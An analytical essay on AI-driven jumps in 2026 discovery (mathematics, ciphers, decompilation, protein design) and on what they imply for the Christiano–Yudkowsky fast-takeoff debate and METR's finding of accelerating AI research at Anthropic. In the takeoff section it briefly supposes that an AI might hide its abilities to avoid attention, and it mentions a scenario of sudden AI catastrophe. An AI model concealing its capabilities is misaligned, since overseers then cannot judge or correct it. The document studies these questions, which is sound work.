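A list of problems fixed in advance makes a better test. In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň collect problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and record the earliest public solution they can find for each. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another fixed list, whose problems are graded by their significance to mathematicians. According to the Understanding AI comment, AI systems had solved three of its 50 problems by August, mostly less interesting ones.

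None of these counts measures practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct use for any of the October results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by so little that he didn't expect anyone to deploy it. But he expected the ideas to have practical uses once mathematicians understood them.

### Historical ciphers

Before 2026, a small community of scholars and hobbyists worked on unsolved historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, kept one of the main lists of these ciphers. Some researchers were already building AI tools to solve them, and La Nación's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026) describes a team of cryptologists and linguists using AI on thousands of enciphered documents. But the sudden progress came from general models. Tomokiyo told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on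 his list since mid-September.

In six hours, AI engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. He worked only from a blurry reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs that different specialists usually do.

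The letter had been ignored in an online archive, rather than studied seriously for two centuries without success. Church thought the work could have taken a person weeks without digital tools. He said historians "have more important problems to solve". OpenAI had not yet released Astra on 1 August, so this use came at most eleven weeks after its release, compared with a median transfer lag of three and a half years in the earlier table.

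Readable text is a strong check only when a cipher is long enough. Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! possible keys, equivalent to about 88 bits of information. English is predictable enough that each letter of a message rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of wrong keys, so the minimum length for a unique solution is roughly:

88 / 3.2 = 28 letters

If the cipher uses 100 symbols, each of which could stand for any letter, the key contains 470 bits and the minimum length rises to about 147 letters. Several unrelated messages may fit a shorter ciphertext. The Marmont letter has two dozen lines, and Tomokiyo checked Church's solution.

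Shorter ciphers leave more room for error. In September 2026, Schneier reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher is only two lines long, and a reader's comment linked to a claimed refutation of the solution. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) also raises doubts about the reliability of AI decipherments. Some of the solutions since September may therefore be wrong.

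### Rebuilding the code of old games

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine instructions and discards most of the names and comments. Decompilation recovers source code from the finished program. Volunteers decompiling old video games often aimed for code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original.

Suppose a game multiplies a number by eight. The original compiler might have produced a multiplication or an equivalent shift of the number's binary digits by three places. A volunteer decompiling the game rewrites each line until the compiled output matches the original. An AI agent can run the same comparison automatically and use the list of mismatched instructions to decide what to try next. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) gives this automatic check as the reason the work suits AI agents.

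Volunteer teams used to spend years reverse engineering a single game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now easily does what had been very difficult and slow. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked the progress of these projects, announced that it was closing. Its operator, Luke Street, blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who copied existing projects to build on them, according to *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* (Adam, 2026). *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) also reports that "bad actors" were abusing openly shared code. The closure is therefore evidence about the community's morale as well as the models' ability. By November, some other decompilation groups had also given up, according to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*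 (McClure, 2026).

This change is hard to convert into years of progress. The time a game took depended on how many volunteers joined and how much free time they had, so the old pace is a poor guide to how fast a paid team could have worked.

### Protein design

Protein design had strong specialised models before general-purpose language models arrived. Researchers commonly use one network to generate a protein's shape, another to choose a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and a third to predict whether the result will attach to a target molecule. They then make the most promising candidates in a laboratory.

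OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general-purpose models can design proteins through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, though specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) reports an overall success rate of 11%. If that rate applied equally to every target and each design were independent, a laboratory would need to test about 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds.

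GPT-6's 11% success rate is better evidence of how little adaptation a general model needs to enter protein design than of general models overtaking specialised ones. RFdiffusion, a specialised model published in 2023, had a reported success rate of 19% across five targets, although its targets and laboratory tests differed from GPT-6's. Feedback is slower than in mathematics because software can only predict whether a protein will bind, and testing the prediction requires making the protein.

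### Discovery rates up to August 2026

The August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the overall pace of discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. It found the sharpest acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The fourth column below projects the 2026 figure to a full year and compares it with 2025.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 total credited to AI |
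|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The credits probably understate AI's role, since people don't always report which tools they used. The number of vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of their importance. Twelve of cURL's 15 AI-credited finds were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The total number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months after disclosure.

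The note reports some acceleration in mathematics, though it was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers doesn't measure the number of discoveries. AI had helped solve three problems from several famous lists. Mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from one of these lists, Ben Green's 100 open problems, from 2019 to 2025.

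The Erdős problems provide more data, but the dates of their solutions are uncertain. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, before most of the AI results. That is over five a month, but some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. The note's own series also shows an unexplained rise in 2024.

The note's mathematics data end before the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is on three of the note's lists, so the proof changes three of its series. The note's finding of modest acceleration is therefore out of date. Its lists are also too short to replace djbinder's broader count.

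The note found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the work of making programs or methods more efficient. Each yearly release of Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, is tested on the same machine and problems. The four releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than their predecessors, and Gurobi did not credit AI in any of the announcements. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, researchers have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, and five AI contributions account for a fairly small part of that. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by 23%, which was not an unusually large reduction for that contest. Progress on the Stockfish chess engine did not accelerate either.

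These tasks can all be scored easily and automatically, so easy checking is not enough to produce a jump. According to the note, AI companies may be keeping their best optimisation results secret, and people have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities. In April, for example, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them. Part of the acceleration in finding vulnerabilities may therefore come from extra effort, which could also have produced more discoveries with older tools.

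### Neglected problems and heavily studied ones

Neglect is the best explanation for the sudden progress on ciphers. Many ciphers had received only occasional attention. The old methods worked, and the main obstacle was the time they took. Game decompilation was similar because it relied on unpaid volunteers. In both fields, the models made sustained work cheap, so some of the same progress might have come years earlier if someone had paid people to do it.

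Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the 1,179 Erdős problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, had expected that modern techniques unknown to Erdős could solve many of the obscure ones. This would be a catch-up jump within mathematics, since the ideas already existed.

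Neglect can't be the explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, which had attracted leading mathematicians for more than a century. The problems in djbinder's top 100 are also unlikely to have been neglected, because the ranking selects those that papers discuss most. Progress on these problems required models that could do mathematics better, or at least differently.

People can study a problem heavily and still overlook a technique from another field. The counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Leech and colleagues report that the October paper on the Riemann zeta function presents its contribution as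 making two existing methods compatible. A model that has learned from papers in every branch may find such combinations more easily than specialists.

If overlooked combinations explain much of the jump, progress on existing problems should slow as the models use up those combinations. Tao (2026) warns that AI is consuming good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He points out that new questions are easy to invent, but most of them would teach mathematicians very little. A slowdown in the counts could therefore mean that the models had used up the overlooked combinations, or that mathematicians had no good problems left to give them.

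## Counts of discontinuities and their causes

The burst of mathematical results in 2026 probably counts as a discontinuity, but one striking case is weak evidence about how common such jumps are. To find out, researchers have measured how far each new record departed from the old trend, across long lists of trends in AI and in technology generally.

### Large jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, ranging from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. Many of these jumps departed from sparse or noisy records. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a hundred years that was also a clear break from an established pattern. Ten events caused all of these clear breaks. Only two trends, chess ratings and ImageNet error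 rates, came from AI, and neither had a jump of ten years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events one by one. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Likely cause | Events |
|---|---|
| A technology that worked elsewhere could now cross the Atlantic | Telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), non-stop flight (1919), intercontinental missile (1957) |
| New science | Nuclear weapons (1945), a high-temperature superconductor (1987) |
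| Somebody chose to build something far bigger or more extreme | Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun, George Washington Bridge |

The Atlantic crossings most resemble catch-up jumps. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes became faster for another 16 years before one could cross without stopping, and by then it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts puts that first nonstop flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic.

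As in the simple model of a catch-up jump, a faster-improving technology had advanced for years without affecting the record. But the delay came from a technical limit, not because people had overlooked planes. Convolutional networks were in a similar position in the 1990s.

Investment also played a part. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Nuclear weapons combined a new physical process with a sudden increase in effort, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed to the discontinuity.

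Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but one would expect it if a new method improves the record and then keeps improving faster than the old one.

Jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Few people want a ship to be large for its own sake, so a single ambitious engineer can break the record by a wide margin. Grace leaves open whether jumps are generally more common where people put less effort into improving the measure, as the neglect explanation would predict.

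### Sempere's attempt at a base rate

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so its figures are at best a loose upper limit on how often an ordinary technology jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere criticised this kind of selection, including in his own earlier work, because searching for discontinuities can't show how common they are. He instead used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't chosen them for being abrupt.

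Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50. He assumed that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of those 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which leaves four, or 8%. AI Impacts' comparable figure was 32% of trends.

Sempere's sample is less biased, but his measurements are much rougher. He usually made his judgement after reading an encyclopedia article, and he suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. The two studies also count different things. A broad category such as aviation contains many separate trends, so it is more likely to include a jump than a single trend is.

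For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30%, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He called this adjustment unprincipled. Critics replied that GPT-3's performance had followed a known relationship with computing power, so the 30% is little more than a guess.

### Smooth averages in six areas of algorithms

Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms is closer to AI, covering logic solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Progress was mostly smooth on the scale of years, and better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware.

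The speed of progress varied widely. Solvers for one kind of planning problem roughly doubled in speed each year, while logic solvers needed about 10% less time each year. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, although people used far more computing power on the later records.

A broad index may not show a catch-up jump in a narrow field, because averaging can hide abrupt changes in its parts. For example, one logical formula took solvers 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Other formulas in the same collection, which no solver could solve at first, became easy within a few years. João Marques-Silva, who compiled the figures, chose formulas that showed fast progress, so they are not typical.

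The survey ends in 2013, just as convolutional networks were spreading through computer vision. It is therefore good evidence that hand-engineered algorithms usually improved steadily, but it can't show what happened when learned methods replaced them.

### Two causes in one chess rating

The Swedish chess ratings jumped in 2008, when faster machines and Deep Rybka 3 arrived together, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. By Grace's estimates, four times as many processor cores should add 60 to 120 Elo points and a 64-bit operating system about 30, so the new machines could easily explain the 120 points the average program gained.

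At the trend rate of 50 points a year, the leading program's four-year lead over the trend equals about 200 points. If the program gained as much from the hardware as the average one did, 120 of those points came from hardware and 80 from better software, and the lead shrinks to a year and a half. Subtracting all 120 points is probably too much, because the trend already includes gains from earlier hardware upgrades.

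Even the part that came from better software wasn't a catch-up jump, because Deep Rybka 3 was a new version of the program that already led the list, not a method from another field. The Swedish ratings then showed almost no net progress up to 2012, whereas a newly arrived general method should have kept improving quickly.

### One change of method that looks smooth

With language models, by contrast, a single change can look like years of steady progress. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. In small models, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the computation needed only eightfold.

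Because the transformer's advantage grows with computation, they then extrapolated to the scale of training in 2023, which gave a total gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. Chinchilla rebalancing changes how developers divide training compute between a larger network and more training text. A 2020 rule put most of any increase in compute toward a larger network, while the 2022 rule, named after a DeepMind model, increases network size and training text in equal proportion. Together, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

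To see how one switch can produce a smooth curve, suppose that a new method is no better than the old one at today's budgets, but that its advantage grows with computation *C* as *C*^0.35. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. After *t* years, the advantage is:

4.1^(0.35*t*) ≈ 1.64^*t*

The new method is then 12 times as efficient as the old one after five years and about 140 times after ten. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line that starts at the switch. Someone who saw only the line might attribute it to a steady stream of inventions, though nobody had invented anything since the first year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is similar, with the efficiency of modern transformers growing by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

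By the same arithmetic, a field that keeps the old method for five years while its budgets grow, and only then switches, gets the twelvefold gain all at once. So whether a change of method looks abrupt depends partly on how early people adopt it. Language researchers switched to transformers within a year or two, when the advantage was still fairly small compared with what it later became.

The extrapolation extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable weights. Researchers have also spent much more time learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two main changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated difference in growth rates by a quarter, but the exact multiplier is much less certain.

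### Breaks in a combined scale of AI ability

Single AI tests rarely last long enough to establish a trend, because models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into one scale. They gave each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, then found the values that best fitted this formula:

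expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

If α is 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 73% on a test with a difficulty of 1, and 27% on a test with a difficulty of 3. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models connect their tests.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the bend came in April 2024, and progress afterwards was 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

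Later data made the case for a break much stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best fit was separate lines for ordinary language models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with strict limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

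In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. When reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started nearly five points above the earlier one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the best model was about 19 points above the earlier trend, or roughly three years ahead, mostly because of faster growth rather than the initial jump.

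Companies train reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This method had already succeeded in games, so the break could be partly a catch-up jump. But companies also began to use more computation for each answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI can't separate the two effects. The data end in August 2026, before the largest wave of mathematical results, so they can't show whether those results came with another break.

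### Counting the cases

The next table lists 14 cases in which a new method took the lead or greatly sped up progress. The ranges in the second column come from different measures or baselines. The ratings of effort and computation are rough judgements.

| Case | Years early | Method from outside the field | Earlier effort | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, tree search (2006–12) | About 4 | Partly | Low | Moderate |
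| Go, neural networks (2015–17) | 5 to 11 | Yes | Low | Very large |
| Poker, regret minimization (2007) | Unknown | No | Low | Moderate |
| Labelling images, ImageNet (2012) | 3 to 13 | Yes | High | Large |
| Detecting objects (2013) | Around 10, very uncertain | Yes | High | Large |
| Recognising faces (2014) | None | Yes | High | Unclear |
| Retinal photographs (2016) | Unknown | Yes | Moderate | Unclear |
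| Google Translate (2016) | Over 10, according to Google | Yes | High | Unclear |
| Answering questions, BERT (2018) | Under 1 | Yes | High | Large |
| Protein structure (2018–20) | 1 to over 10 | Partly | High | Large |
| Chess, Stockfish's network (2020) | About 2 | Yes | High | None during play |
| Weather forecasts (2023) | 4 to 6 | Yes | Very high | Large decrease per forecast |
| Mathematics (2026) | 7.5 to over 34 | Yes | Very high | Large |
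| Historical ciphers (2026) | Unknown | Yes | Very low | Large |

Under a strict definition, a discontinuous catch-up jump must be at least ten years early on every reasonable baseline. There must also be a published earlier trend to compare it with, and the method must have worked elsewhere first. None of the 14 cases meets all three conditions. Mathematics comes closest, but it is less than ten years early if the baseline is mathematicians' record year. Google Translate doesn't qualify because Google published no yearly figures.

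A loose definition requires only one plausible estimate of ten years or more and a method that came at least partly from outside the field. Six cases meet it: neural networks in Go, image labelling, object detection, Google Translate, protein structure and mathematics. Dropping the ten-year threshold and counting any improvement from an outside method raises the total to 13 and excludes only poker.

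The last total is almost meaningless as a share, since most of the cases are famous because a new method arrived. Adding fields where learned methods lost at first makes the sample somewhat fairer. There are at least six: optical flow, tabular data, logic solvers, route planning, NetHack and gene changes. The loose count is then 6 out of 20, but the list still leaves out failures that nobody published or found surprising.

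A better estimate of how many AI discontinuities are catch-up jumps would start from a list of breaks chosen by someone who didn't know their causes. The closest existing list is very short. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress in either of its AI trends. Of the smaller breaks, Rybka's in 2008 did not come from an outside method, and the one that came with reasoning models may have come only partly from an outside method.

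Even in the six cases that meet the loose definition, the new method was rarely the only change. Grace quotes an email in which Yann LeCun attributes the 2012 ImageNet victory to his "good old convolutional net", but also to very efficient code for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks. Stockfish comes closest to a test of the method by itself, because its developers compared the old and new versions under the same conditions. The lead in that case was about two years.

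Neglect doesn't explain the pattern well either. Five of the six cases were in fields that had already attracted a lot of effort, and only Go had depended mainly on small teams. The most neglected field in the table, historical ciphers, has no record of yearly progress. People rarely keep careful records in fields that few people work on, so the jumps that neglect best explains may be the hardest to count.

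## Whether catch-up jumps are evidence for a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is an abrupt transition to AI far beyond human ability, with little warning from slightly weaker systems. Catch-up jumps look like evidence for one. Go programs were weaker than the best human players for more than thirty years, then passed them within three years of first using deep networks. If general intelligence also depends on a method that nobody has yet found or applied well, AI could pass people at most kinds of work just as abruptly.

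Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a fast takeoff is unlikely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly weaker AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his test, which is that world output should double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano thus expects four years of roughly 19% annual growth before any year of 100% growth, compared with about 3% a year now. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

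Yudkowsky expected no such intermediate period. In his main scenario, the economy grows at an ordinary rate until AI causes a sudden catastrophe.

### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky concluded from Go that an earlier system can contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights without having 95% of the effect. AlphaGo added only a few new ideas to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. His other main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world.

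Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could greatly improve their abilities in those areas. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has no sales department. Its sales soar when somebody starts one, but few companies would make that mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear physics either. Skills that developed for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for it, which suggests that a small change in design can add many abilities at once.

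AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a related argument, that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. If today's systems are a single insight away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, finding that insight could produce a jump. AI Impacts found this argument weak because people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet large discontinuities are rare.

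### Christiano's argument from neglect

Christiano argued that the jump in Go happened because hardly anyone had invested in playing it better. He distinguished innovations, which a few people can develop quickly, from industries, where many people compete to improve something valuable. The Wright brothers' first plane was an innovation, but it had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He thought the development of nuclear weapons was about as extreme a case as was plausible for AI, and even that took years of expensive work.

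He also expected some warning before a new method took the lead, because new methods usually start out worse than old ones. Nobody may notice the improvement in a small field until the new method overtakes the old one, but in a large field people see it and invest earlier. An observer can then compare the two trends and predict roughly when they will cross. Optical flow fits this description well, since networks trailed engineered methods before catching up.

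The cases counted earlier give his explanation only mixed support, since most of the possible ten-year jumps came in fields that were already crowded. But they don't refute it, because the estimates are uncertain enough that most of those jumps could have been smaller than ten years.

### Smooth trends in hindsight and investors' foresight

Yudkowsky first answered that people can usually find a smooth metric afterwards, which extended his complaint about measuring Go in stones. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper about better benchmark scores, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A historian with the right metric would see steady growth, even though people at the time would have had little warning.

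This weakens the practical value of a smooth graph more than it weakens Christiano's prediction. He had committed in advance to a metric, world output, on which Yudkowsky expected a different result. But output could stay on trend while the underlying technology moved far ahead. Regulators might keep capable AI out of much of the economy, as Yudkowsky expected them to do with self-driving cars, and an AI that wanted to avoid attention might hide its abilities.

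Yudkowsky's second answer was that investors often miss what later looks obvious. Financial markets reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis, although many people were trying to profit from better predictions, and he saw no reason for AI companies to have more foresight. But a reaction a few weeks late is weak evidence that rich companies would overlook a valuable improvement for years. Google's three-year delay in applying transformers to images supports him better, although the gain in accuracy was so small that Google lost little by waiting.

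Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as evidence for his view without saying what else it predicted before the end of the world. Christiano asked for such predictions, but Yudkowsky had no clear short-term forecast they could bet on.

### Where a field begins and ends

Whether a field counts as neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. One commenter on the debate pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After a sudden breakthrough in AI, someone could defend Christiano's theory in the same way, by arguing that many people were working on AI but few on the technique that worked.

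Christiano replied that the same objection applies to solar panels, semiconductors or any other technology. If unknown techniques often overtook established ones without warning, the history of these industries should contain many abrupt jumps in things people care about, and he thought such jumps were a small minority. Another participant suggested that progress looks jumpier in a narrow field because a broad one averages over many small advances. That makes the theory more consistent, but someone still has to decide how broadly to define the field before seeing the result. The safest choice is probably to measure the outcome people were paying for, such as crossing the Atlantic quickly, regardless of the machine used.

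The commenter also questioned the direction of cause and effect. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract more people than fields that depend on a few difficult insights. Crowded fields might therefore progress smoothly because of the kind of problem they contain. In that case, spending more on AI would speed up progress without necessarily making it smoother.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different issue about Sempere's list of technologies. Petroleum use may have jumped, but that happens whenever a better technology replaces a worse one. Nobody was trying to maximise petroleum use, so a more relevant question is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances jumped. Similarly, transformers quickly took over language processing research, but BERT barely departed from the trend in question answering.

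Shah also distinguished the number of people who do a job from the number who try to improve how it is done, so a field with many workers can still be neglected. He estimated that European scribes spent about 25,000 person-years annually copying manuscripts when the printing press appeared, while presumably far less effort went into finding a faster method.

### A worked example with invented probabilities

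Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a jump should change someone's mind. Take two views of AI. On the jumpy view, progress can leap ahead anywhere, including in crowded fields. On the gradual view, leaps happen mainly under neglect. After an observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | jumpy view) / P(observation | gradual view)

Suppose someone initially gives the jumpy view a probability of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. This probability and the ones below are invented.

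| Observation | Probability on the jumpy view | Probability on the gradual view | Ratio | New probability of the jumpy view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in a neglected field | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 38% |
| Jump in a crowded field | 30% | 5% | 6 | 75% |
| No jump in a crowded field | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 27% |

The fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff views both predict jumps in neglected fields, so one such jump is very weak evidence for either view. It would take about eight independent jumps of this kind to provide as much evidence as one jump in a crowded field.

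Crowded fields that didn't jump are also evidence. If one crowded field jumps and five others don't, the combined ratio is 6 × 0.74⁵, or about 1.3, which puts the probability of the jumpy view at 39%. Counting only the field that jumped would put it at 75%. Face recognition, question answering and weather forecasting all attracted plenty of effort and had no ten-year jump when networks arrived, so leaving them out would bias the estimate toward the jumpy view.

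Mathematics is the most important case to classify, and most of the disagreement about how to interpret the mathematical results is over whether it was a crowded field. If it was, the burst of solved problems in 2026 favours the jumpy view by six to one. But Shah's distinction applies here too. Thousands of mathematicians were proving theorems, but until recently far fewer people were building machines to do it. Somebody who held the gradual view might therefore have given a jump in mathematics a 20% chance instead of 5%. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and the probability of the jumpy view would rise only to 43%.

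AI Impacts said in advance that it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already worked to improve. Progress in mathematics arguably meets both conditions. But someone who accepts the jumpy view still doesn't know when a jump will come. Shah noted that a 24% chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a technology's history is easily compatible with a 5% chance of one at a particular point, such as the arrival of roughly human-level AI.

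### AI research as a crowded field

If catch-up jumps depend on neglect, a fast takeoff would need some important part of AI to be lagging still, despite the money now going into it. The best candidate is AI research itself. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, but general-purpose language models are now being applied to it, as they were to mathematics. Christiano agreed in 2021 that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero had improved at games, the process would be extremely fast. He doubted that AI would improve this way, because so many people would already be working on it.

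METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. Staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

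The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined scale of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

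The last figure may be due to earlier scores understating how good Anthropic's models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or to Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

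This is a small departure from trend when measured in years of past progress, but its possible cause makes it important. Making 1.9 years of progress in one year puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of trend. At that constant pace, it would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead.

The acceleration nonetheless surprised informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected much, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about foresight. But Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, so people who believed that estimate had been warned.

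### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies. AI ability depends on training computation and on better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve by more than twice as much as before. Suppose algorithms used to contribute half of all progress and computation the other half. If *x* is the speed-up in algorithms, then:

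0.5*x* + 0.5 = 2, so *x* = 3

If algorithms contributed two-thirds, *x* is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computation for experiments. With the same computation, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra ends up guessing that AI makes each researcher about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar, twelvefold gain, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

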